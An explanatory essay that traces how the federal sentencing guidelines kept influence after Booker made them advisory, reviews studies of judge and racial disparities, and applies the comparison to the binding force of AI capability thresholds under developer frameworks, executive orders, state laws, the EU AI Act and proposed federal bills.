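Breyer asked which system Congress would have preferred now that it could not have the one it wrote. He expected appeals to even out some of the differences between judges, but wrote that the Court could not and did not claim this would provide the uniformity Congress had sought. The New York Times reported in January 2005 that no party had proposed the remedy, although the Justice Department had suggested a form of advisory guidelines as a fallback. Breyer left it to Congress to design a permanent system, but Congress never took up the task, according to the retrospective essay *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*.

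### What judges still have to do

The Court removed only two provisions. One required judges to sentence within the range unless they had grounds for a departure, and the other set the rules for appeals. In 2003 Congress had made the appeal rules stricter by telling appeals courts to review departures without deferring to the trial judge. The guidelines were therefore most binding just before they became advisory, so comparing later sentences with those from 2004 may make the change look larger than comparing them with those from 2002.

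Judges must calculate and consider the guideline range, weigh other aims such as deterrence and avoiding unwarranted disparities, and state their reasons. Either side can appeal, and the appeals court decides whether the sentence is unreasonable.

Later rulings determined how much pressure this puts on judges. *Rita v. United States* (2007) allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. *Gall v. United States* (2007) barred them from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable and limited them to checking for an abuse of discretion (Yang 2013, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*). *Kimbrough* let judges reject a range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. Together, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* gave trial judges more freedom than *Booker* alone had.

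The guidelines still carry more weight than a suggestion. A judge who stays within the range has less reason to fear an appeal, and everyone in the courtroom starts from the same numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

### How often sentences fall within the range

In fiscal 2025, just over half of federal sentences fell within the guideline range. The figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*:

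| Sentence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below it, with the prosecution's support | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below it, without the prosecution's support | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above it | 3,139 | 4.8% |

*Shares do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.*

Prosecutors supported more than half of the sentences below the range, often to reward a defendant for helping an investigation or pleading guilty early, so a sentence outside the range did not always mean that the judge had rejected the guidelines. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in fewer than one case in five.

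The share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 48.6 per cent in 2016 to 41.9 per cent in 2022, then rose to 51.5 per cent in 2025. The mix of cases affects this share, so the rise does not by itself show that judges returned to the guidelines. In 2025, immigration cases made up 38 per cent of the total, and about 70 per cent of them ended within the range, compared with only about 40 per cent of other cases. If immigration cases had made up a quarter of the total and no judge had behaved differently, the overall share would have been about 48 per cent. Comparing cases of the same type is therefore a better way to tell whether judges have changed.

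Sentencing also varies by location. Judges stayed within the range in 75 per cent of cases in the Southern District of Georgia, but in only 35 per cent in the Northern District. Some of these differences come from prosecutors. The Southern District of California and the Western District of Texas both lie on the Mexican border and handle many immigration cases, but 48 per cent of defendants in the California district got a lower sentence through an early-plea programme, compared with 0.1 per cent in the Texas district.

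Lynch and Omori, in *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, found something similar in drug trafficking cases. Sentencing practices varied by place and became entrenched, so courts largely absorbed reforms from above into what they already did. Changing the legal force of a tier may therefore have less effect than its drafters expect.

The within-range share is also a poor measure of consistency. If every judge set sentences 10 per cent below the bottom of the range, no sentence would fall within it, but the judges would agree perfectly. If the range were 100 to 125 months, two judges could stay within it every time and still differ by 25 months.

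### Differences between judges

Researchers can better measure consistency in the many federal courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. With enough cases, each judge in a courthouse gets about the same mix of crimes and criminal records. If one judge's average sentence is much longer than a colleague's, the judge is probably the reason for the difference.

Sentences differed widely between judges before the guidelines. Yang cites a 1974 experiment in which federal judges read identical reports on defendants. One defendant got three years from one judge and twenty from another. Studies of real cases found that the mandatory guidelines reduced these differences, but only moderately. By one estimate, the judge's identity explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.2 per cent ten years later. Both figures are low because most of the variation comes from differences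 between the crimes and the offenders.

The first study of judges after *Booker* covered ten judges in Boston. Ryan Scott found in 2010 that the judge's effect on sentence length had almost doubled, as Yang recounts. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the court's more lenient and more severe judges differed by more than two years on average. Some judges went below the guideline range in about 16 per cent of cases, as they had before 2005, while others now did so in as many as 53 per cent. Ten judges in one city could easily be unusual, so the study is weak evidence about the whole country.

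Yang's own study was national. She linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges and checked for random assignment. Her 2013 working paper measures disparity by how many months a judge one standard deviation harsher than average adds to a sentence. The figure was 2.6 months before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, about one in six is at least that harsh. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), used almost 400,000 defendants and also found that disparities between judges had doubled.

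An older study of 25 cities, which Yang also cites, reported the expected difference between judges. For a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges drawn at random is about 1.13 standard deviations, so her figures can be put roughly on the same scale:

| Period | Expected gap between two judges | Share of average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87, before the guidelines took hold | 4.9 months | 17% |
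| 1988–93, mandatory | 3.9 months | 11% |
| 2000 to January 2005, mandatory | about 2.9 months | about 6% |
| After *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, to 2009 | about 6 months | about 12% |

*The last two rows convert Yang's working-paper figures and assume an average sentence of 50 months.*

The two studies covered different courts and kinds of case, so small differences in the table mean little. Judges differed by more months under the advisory guidelines than in 1986–87, but sentences had also become longer. As a share of the average sentence, the gap was smaller than before the guidelines and about the same as in the guidelines' first years. Making the guidelines advisory seems to have undone much of the gain in consistency, but probably not all of it by 2009.

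These averages may also hide some disagreement. A judge who is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague who does the reverse, even though the choice of judge matters a great deal to each defendant.

Part of the increase may have come from weaker appellate review. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach, whose 2011 study Yang cites, found that judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents differed more when appeals courts deferred to them. New judges may also have contributed. Those appointed after *Booker* sentenced outside the range more often than judges with experience of the mandatory system, who were perhaps used to treating the range as normal. If so, the effect of making a tier advisory would grow as officials retire, and a study of the first two or three years would miss much of it.

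Later data show that wide differences continued in some places. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within 30 cities, using sentences from 2005 to 2017. The Commission calculated how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range, and compared that figure with the average for the judge's city.

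Law360 reported that sentences from the harshest and most lenient of 24 Chicago judges were 49.5 percentage points apart from 2011 to 2017, measured against the bottom of the guideline range. If the bottom of the range was 100 months and the harshest judge usually gave 95, the most lenient would usually have given about 45. This is the gap between two extremes, so it isn't comparable with Yang's figures, which describe a typical difference. With only about 120 cases per judge, some judges will also have ended up nearer the extremes by chance.

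In other courthouses, judges' sentences hardly differed. In 2021, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal court records, compared the median prison sentences of judges within each of 159 courthouses. The medians differed by more than 60 months in five courthouses, were identical in seven, and were within six months of one another in another thirty. Judges can evidently agree closely under advisory guidelines, but the guidelines do not ensure that they will.

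### The part played by prosecutors

Some of the apparent disagreement between judges may come from differences in the charges. Mandatory minimum sentences remained binding after *Booker* because statutes set them, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges that carry them.

Yang found that the use of mandatory minimums varied with the judge. Prosecutors can add a mandatory minimum after the court has assigned the case by filing a new set of charges, called a superseding indictment. If they decided whether to charge one before anyone knew which judge would hear the case, random assignment would spread the minimums evenly across judges. The minimums would then make judges' sentences more alike, since the most lenient judges could not go below them.

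When Yang left out the cases with mandatory minimums, her measures of disparity fell by almost half. This doesn't prove that prosecutors caused half of the disparity, because those cases tend to have long sentences, and judges can differ by more months on long sentences than on short ones. Removing them would reduce the measured disparity anyway. But judges' behaviour alone can't easily explain the uneven charging.

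The finding weakens the argument for making the guidelines mandatory again. If judges had less discretion, the prosecutor's choice of charge would determine more of the sentence. Nobody assigns prosecutors' decisions at random, and courts don't review most of them on appeal. Yang instead recommended stricter appellate review and an end to mandatory minimums.

### The dispute over race

Differences between judges don't necessarily harm one racial group more than another, so researchers have studied racial disparity separately. They disagree about whether it grew after *Booker*.

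The Sentencing Commission reported in 2010 that demographic differences in sentences had been smaller when the guidelines were binding, especially after Congress tightened the rules for appeals in 2003. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi disputed the Commission's claims in 2013. They followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that racial disparity had increased since *Booker*. Fischman and Schanzenbach had gone further in 2012. They concluded that disparities were generally lower when judges had more discretion, and that mandatory minimums had become a more important source of disparity (quoted in a research review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission).

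Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that racial disparity in sentencing increased after *Booker*. Black defendants then received sentences two months longer than those of comparable white defendants, an effect equal to 4 per cent of the average sentence.

The researchers differ partly because they begin at different stages of a case. Suppose the police arrest a black man and a white man with the same amount of a drug. The prosecutor charges only the black man with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum, and the judge gives him ten years and the white man five. A study that compares defendants facing the same minimum won't compare these two, so it will find no disparity. A study that starts from the arrest will find a five-year gap. Both results are correct, but the first covers only the judge's decision, while the second also covers the prosecutor's.

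They also use different methods to separate the effect of *Booker* from other changes. If the racial gap had grown by half a month every year from 2001 to 2009 for reasons unrelated to the courts, the average gap for 2005–2009 would be 2.25 months larger than for 2001–2004. Someone who simply compared the two periods would wrongly attribute all of that difference to *Booker*. Starr and Rehavi tried to avoid this error by looking for a break in the trend when the law changed.

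Their approach can miss an effect that builds up slowly. Yang found that racial disparities after *Booker* were greater among judges appointed after the decision, and hardly any of those judges were on the bench in early 2005. She also found that prosecutors responded to the judges' new freedom by charging black defendants with binding mandatory minimums. The decision may therefore have had little immediate effect on racial disparity but made it worse over the following years.

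The effect of discretion also depends on who has it. Cohen and Yang (*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, 2019) used random assignment to compare judges in a sample of more than 500,000 defendants. The gap between black defendants and similar defendants of other races was 3.0 months wider under judges appointed by Republican presidents than under those appointed by Democrats. The same advisory rule could therefore produce different results in two countries, or in one country in different decades.

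### Consistency and badly founded tiers

Defenders of binding guidelines argue that nobody should spend extra months in prison because of which judge was randomly assigned to the case. Marvin Frankel, the federal judge whose criticism helped start the reform movement, called the almost unchecked power of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. After *Booker*, the Chicago prosecutor Patrick Fitzgerald complained that large sentencing differences between judges and between districts had returned. William Sessions, a judge and former chair of the Sentencing Commission, suggested restoring mandatory guidelines in a new form. Yang's figures support their concern about differences between judges.

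Prominent critics of the binding system, including the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes, objected to its rigidity and to the power it gave prosecutors. Baron-Evans and Stith later argued in *Booker Rules* (2012) that the advisory system had made sentencing more rational and transparent and needed no repair. In a 2010 Commission survey of trial judges, 75 per cent said that the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 per cent preferred the mandatory ones. Judges know sentencing well, but they also had an interest in keeping the discretion that the advisory system gave them.

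The two sides partly have different goals. Disparity is the difference between judges' sentences, while critics of the old system often cared more about how far sentences were from just ones. Suppose the just sentence for some crime is 100 months, but a badly founded tier sets it at 200. If ten judges all follow the tier, there is no disparity, but every sentence is 100 months too long. If the tier becomes advisory and five of the judges drop to 120 months, the two groups differ by 80 months, but the average error falls from 100 months to 60.

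The same freedom does harm when the tier is well founded. If the tier's 100 months was correct and five judges drop to 60, the average error rises from zero to 20 months. Both changes would appear as increased disparity in a study like Yang's. Consistency is therefore valuable only if the tier is roughly right. Under the 100-to-1 crack ratio, greater consistency meant that more people got a sentence the Commission came to consider unjustified.

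Nobody can observe the just sentence, but the direction in which judges depart from the guidelines hints at whether the ranges are sound. Douglas Berman, a law professor, pointed out to Law360 that the Commission's 2019 report compared judges with their city's average, and that even the harshest were sentencing below the guideline minimum. He thought the report showed a growing dislike of overly severe guidelines as well as growing disparity. In 2025, sentences below the range outnumbered those above it by about nine to one. Many of the lower sentences rewarded cooperation or an early plea, but excluding all those that prosecutors supported still leaves a ratio of about four to one. If the ranges were sound and judges merely had different preferences, we would expect a more even split.

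Sentencing figures for 2025 give no sign that judges as a group avoid the drug tiers more than the robbery tiers, although the drug tiers have weaker foundations. The Commission based its robbery tiers largely on past sentences and its drug tiers on the weights in the 1986 Act. Judges used their power under *Booker* to leave the range, known as a variance, in 44.8 per cent of robbery cases and 43.2 per cent of drug trafficking cases. More robbery sentences fell within the range (40.5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for drug trafficking) because prosecutors reward cooperation and early pleas more often in drug cases. The variance totals combine all drugs and include variances that prosecutors supported, so they could conceal strong objections to a particular tier. A reviewer could not have found the flaw in the crack ratio by counting departures alone.

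## Choosing the binding force of an AI threshold

A federal judge must calculate the guideline range but may then sentence outside it, so the same scheme binds at one step and leaves a choice at the next. AI rules also mix duties with choices, and calling a whole scheme "mandatory" or "voluntary" hides this. A reviewer will learn more from four questions:

1. Does the law fix the threshold, or can the developer choose it?
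2. Must anyone test the model against it?
3. Must the developer do something in particular when a model crosses it?
4. Can anyone outside the company stop the model?

A firm answer to one question may achieve little if the others are left open. If a law requires tests but lets the company choose the threshold, the company can comply by choosing one that no model will reach. If an official can stop a model but no threshold exists, developers have to guess which models the official will stop.

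### The record of voluntary schemes

A developer's own safety framework leaves all four answers to the developer, which can later change them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone loses customers, and less careful rivals may end up with the most capable models. But companies are most tempted to skimp on safeguards when the race is close, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise.

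Developers have also held back at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused the work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams (2026). Each company decided when to stop and for how long, and nobody outside could have extended either delay.

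On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to give the reports to a committee of independent directors.

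The accord contains no capability threshold. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it has the evaluator assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company could set its alarms to go off only for extreme behaviour, and an evaluator who found them working would have no grounds to object. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

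Still, the accord could have some effect, because directors who have received a bad report can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the problem. The text also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency set a secret threshold. But the order imposes no duty on developers whose models cross it, and the testing scheme is voluntary. Developers that take part can help choose the partners who will see the model early. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

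The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways such a scheme could miss a danger. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

Within weeks of the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The order could not have authorised this, because its framework is voluntary. But it left agencies' existing legal powers untouched and gave companies no new rights to enforce in court.

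A developer in the summer of 2026 therefore faced a voluntary test with a secret threshold, run by a government that had just shown it could take a product off the market. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the institutions it was building, such as the classified benchmarks. After the suspension, companies had more reason to volunteer, because refusing might invite something worse. This kind of pressure can lead many companies to participate, but a company that wants to comply still can't know what level of ability will count against it.

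### What the binding laws require

California's act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must explain how the developer uses thresholds to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. New York and Illinois also build their laws around published frameworks, and Illinois will add outside audits in 2028.

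A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety promises gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less. Suppose two companies test their models on the same practice cyberattack. One promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time, and the other sets its threshold at 80 per cent. If both then build a model that succeeds half the time, only the first company has to add safeguards, and only it would break the law by doing nothing.

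Publication is meant to counteract this, because customers, journalists and rivals can see a weak threshold and complain. That works only if the threshold is clear enough to criticise, and the SaferAI researchers found that most companies' thresholds were not.

An audit does not solve the problem if the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises. According to King, the FRONTIER Act would have an auditor check whether a large developer complied with its own framework, but only very large developers would have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

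California's act gives no official the power to stop a model, and a developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release one.

The EU's rules bind at more points. A provider that cannot rebut the presumption of systemic risk must evaluate its model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act names no capability at which a provider must withhold a model, and the EU's code of practice lets providers define what level of risk is acceptable.

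### Proposals for stopping a model

Several proposals in Congress would let somebody stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who decides, how much proof that person needs, and whether the model stays off during a dispute.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be narrow, for instance barring one group of users or applying only until the developer added a safeguard. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape by retraining it slightly. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out a timetable:

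| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary would usually have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too close for that, the Secretary could act at once and explain why in writing. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal would need a new finding. Anyone who broke an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

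Developers are most exposed during the first 45 days. The Secretary who issued the order must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports it, but also decides the outcome. Apart from some constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. A single federal court in Washington could then set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would stay off during the case unless that court ruled otherwise.

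The bill would restrain the government as well. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the June suspension on that ground, the government would have to offer a hearing and accept an end date. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would never have to use the power, even after a referral. If the Secretary did use it, the developer would have to obey.

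The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) explains that developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. That duty would be useful whichever agency had the power, since an order to stop has no effect if the company can't carry it out.

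Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let a judge decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the federal court in Washington that the model met the draft's test of an imminent disaster. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model, and stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk.

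Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might hurt anyone. This may matter less than it seems, because the government would already have to prove an imminent disaster to win, and a judge would be unlikely to overlook that danger. The lack of deference is a bigger problem, because few judges can assess evidence about AI capabilities quickly, and a model could stay in use while both sides' experts testified.

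Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each week of causing a $1 billion disaster, and suspending it costs the developer and its users $5 million a week. Leaving it running during a court case then carries an expected loss of $10 million a week, so it is better to suspend it first and argue afterwards. If the weekly chance were 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be only $1 million a week, and it would be better to wait for the ruling before suspending it. The break-even point is 0.5 per cent a week, and with so few precedents, a judge and an agency could easily disagree about whether a model's risk is above or below it.

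The best argument for a court is that the government may be neither competent nor fair. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it forced the June suspension. Hashim reads the draft as a targeted company's attempt to protect itself. That may well be right, but self-interest doesn't make the company's fear of unfair treatment unreasonable, because an official with a grudge is no more impartial than the developer.

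Critics also objected that Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which might in time include minimum thresholds. Even so, Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than rival laboratories had done. Hashim preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

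Anthropic responded by promising to rewrite the part of its bill that would override state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but by early December the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws.

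### Amodei's mandatory thresholds

Amodei had asked for tougher rules than his company's draft contained. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his June proposal would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. That is a good reason to let an agency update the thresholds, which the October draft did not allow.

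On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and he outlined five principles for a law. One is that companies should have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced. Another is that they should have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

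The government could also block a model for "unacceptable" risk, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. This power would cover training, internal use and release, and would follow a set administrative process. It would be much stronger than the power in the October draft, which required an imminent danger and a judge's order. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei also presented the principles as a minimum and opposed broad federal limits on state law.

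Bullock liked the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had supported attempted none of what the essay proposed. He expected Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation, and said it could easily prove him wrong by backing a bill that matched the essay. The outline also leaves open the hardest question, which is what the safety thresholds should be.

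Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists do not know how to determine reliably what a model might do in future, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection is strongest if passing a test permits a company to proceed, and weaker if an inconclusive test counts as a failure, though testers can still be confidently wrong.

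The proposed waiting period partly avoids this difficulty because it applies to every powerful new model, regardless of its test results. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the wait was too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and to pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The ban would be a mandatory threshold, and it would need a test for whether a model had surpassed human intellectual abilities. The pause would depend much less on such a judgement.

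| Scheme | Who sets the danger threshold? | Is testing compulsory? | What must the developer do? | Who outside the company can stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Developer | No | Nothing beyond its own promises | Nobody |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | Nothing beyond its own promises | Nobody |
| Order 14409 | NSA director, in secret | No | Nothing | Nobody, under the order |
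| California act | Developer | Yes | Follow its own framework | Nobody, under the act |
| EU AI Act | Provider, with reasons | Yes | Reduce systemic risks | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, subject to federal minimum rules | Yes | Follow its own framework and any federal rules on corrective action | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's October draft | Developer and evaluators | Yes | Publish the findings | Federal judge |
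| Amodei's November outline | Left open | Yes | Meet the threshold before going further | Government |

*The table covers thresholds for danger. Compute thresholds decide which developers the laws cover.*

### How far the sentencing comparison goes

The federal sentencing guidelines kept much of their influence after *Booker* made them advisory, partly because judges still have to calculate the guideline range and give reasons for each sentence, which can be appealed. An AI threshold could be advisory in the same sense. The developer would have to run a fixed test, publish the result, explain any decision to go ahead despite it, and defend that decision before someone able to overrule it. California's act requires parts of this but gives nobody the power to overrule the developer.

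The comparison is weaker when the developer makes the decision, because a developer can profit from releasing a system early, whereas a judge gains nothing from a lenient sentence. In the earlier example, a delay costing $100 million was worthwhile for society once the chance of harm passed 20 per cent. But the developer has a financial reason to count only the share of the harm that it would bear itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. If that share is b, the developer's break-even probability is 20 per cent divided by b. A developer that would bear a quarter of the harm breaks even at 80 per cent, so at any risk between 20 and 80 per cent it would expect to lose money on a delay that society would want. If it would bear only a tenth, the formula gives 200 per cent, which means the delay would lose it money even if the harm were certain.

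Stricter liability would raise b and make companies more likely to follow an advisory threshold. Its effect is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters could cost far more. The formula leaves out conscience, which probably matters to some of the people who run these companies. But regulators can't measure conscience, and a new chief executive may have less of it.

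An AI regulator would also make far fewer decisions than courts do. Courts sentenced about 66,000 people in fiscal 2025, and researchers needed many thousands of cases to show how much judges differed. An AI regulator might make five decisions a year. If it let three of five models proceed despite crossing a threshold, its true rate of leniency could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. A reviewer couldn't tell from those figures whether the regulator was too lenient, and would have to read its reasons in every case.

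Appeals are also less useful for AI. An appeal may shorten an overly long prison sentence, although it can't give back the years already served. But no appeal can recall a virus that has spread or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Wrongly suspending a model is easier to correct, because the company can put it back on sale, as Anthropic could after its three-week suspension. When the possible harm is irreversible, it makes sense to stop the model first and hear the appeal afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows that order, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge to agree before the model is stopped.

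### The best case for each kind of threshold

A mandatory threshold is most useful when companies would accept a precaution together but not alone. Suppose a delay would cost two rivals $100 million each if both delayed, but would cost a company $500 million if it delayed alone, because it would also lose customers. Each may be willing to pay $100 million for safety but not $500 million. A law that binds both companies can solve this problem, while a promise can't, as Anthropic's new condition about having a lead illustrates. The law would help less if a third rival operated in a country without one.

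Everyone has to follow a mandatory threshold even when it is wrong, as judges did with the crack cocaine sentencing tiers for nearly twenty years. A mandatory threshold may also move discretion instead of removing it, as mandatory minimums moved power over sentences from judges to prosecutors. If crossing an AI threshold automatically triggers a delay that costs $100 million, whoever chooses the test, the number of attempts and the passing score effectively decides whether the delay happens. A mandatory response therefore needs an independent tester more than an advisory one does.

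Presumptive thresholds work well when the developer knows much more than the regulator. The developer has the model, the training records and the test logs. If it has to show that its model is an exception, it has a reason to produce evidence, and the safeguards apply if it has none. If the government bore the burden of proof, as it ordinarily does, a company could benefit from knowing as little as possible about its own model.

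A rich developer may overwhelm a small agency with experts and paperwork. If nearly every request for an exception succeeds, the threshold is advisory in practice, and perhaps even weaker if the agency stops reading the requests carefully. A presumption also needs someone other than the developer to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

An advisory threshold is suitable when nobody yet knows whether it is set at the right level. Judges who could reject the crack cocaine sentencing ratio gave some defendants fairer sentences than the official tiers allowed, and an AI regulator could depart from a threshold that new evidence had undermined. Advisory schemes are also quick to start. President Trump gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law six months after his order. Developers may also share doubtful results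 more freely if a bad result doesn't trigger an expensive duty.

All these advantages depend on someone running the test. The order allows a developer to skip the test, so it lacks the duty to calculate that helped keep the sentencing guidelines influential.

### Matching the force to the case

A drafter can decide how binding to make a threshold by asking how good the evidence for it is, whether anyone could correct the harm, and whether the person applying the threshold has a stake in the outcome. The evidence is good if independent testers get similar results and tests have shown some link between those results and real harm. A harm is correctable if someone can withdraw the model and compensate the victims before the damage becomes widespread.

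| Evidence for the threshold | Harm | Who would otherwise decide | Suggested force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Irreversible | Developer | Mandatory |
| Good | Irreversible | Independent body | Presumptive, with a heavy burden on the developer |
| Good | Correctable | Developer | Presumptive, with an outsider ruling on exceptions |
| Good | Correctable | Independent body | Advisory, with written reasons and an appeal |
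| Weak | Irreversible | Developer | Mandatory testing and a temporary hold, which an outsider can lift |
| Weak | Irreversible | Independent body | Presumptive, with an expiry date |
| Weak | Correctable | Developer | Advisory, with mandatory testing and publication |
| Weak | Correctable | Independent body | Advisory |

This proposal draws on both fields, but nobody has tested it. It treats the four questions separately, so a developer may have to run a test even when the threshold is only advisory. Testing is a small burden compared with a long delay, and without it nobody will learn whether the threshold is well chosen.

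If a developer can't rule out that its new model could replace the rare specialists needed to make a new biological weapon, the table suggests a hold that only an outsider can lift, because the evidence is weak, the harm would be irreversible and the developer has a stake in the decision. California's act would let the developer decide under its own framework. For a chatbot that may sometimes give poor advice about minor ailments, the evidence might be equally weak, but the company could correct the model within days, so compulsory tests and published results would probably be enough.

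How a company releases a model can move it from one row to another. A developer can often stop a wave of fraud soon after noticing it by switching off a model that runs on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The same test score may therefore justify an advisory threshold for a hosted model and a mandatory hold for a downloadable one.

Independence is the hardest of the three to judge. The Secretary of Commerce sells no AI models but serves a president who may favour one company or be feuding with another. A legislature worried about both the developer and the government could let the agency suspend a model immediately for, say, 14 days, but require a judge's approval for any extension. At the invented cost of $5 million a week, a mistaken order would waste about $10 million before a court reviewed it, compared with about $32 million over the FRONTIER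 Act's 45 days. The judge would have to rule quickly, and Congress would need to specify whether the model stays suspended if the ruling is late.

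## Exceptions, recorded reasons and revision

A short suspension that needs a judge's approval to continue limits the damage from one mistaken decision, but if the threshold is wrong, officials will keep making mistakes until someone changes it. A scheme that rests on weak evidence therefore needs a way to make exceptions for individual models and to use those exceptions when revising the threshold.

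### Contesting the EU presumption

*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act sets out a detailed procedure for exceptions. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute use in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

The provider may argue in the notice that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. Usually the best argument will be that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the provider can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is well behind those models.

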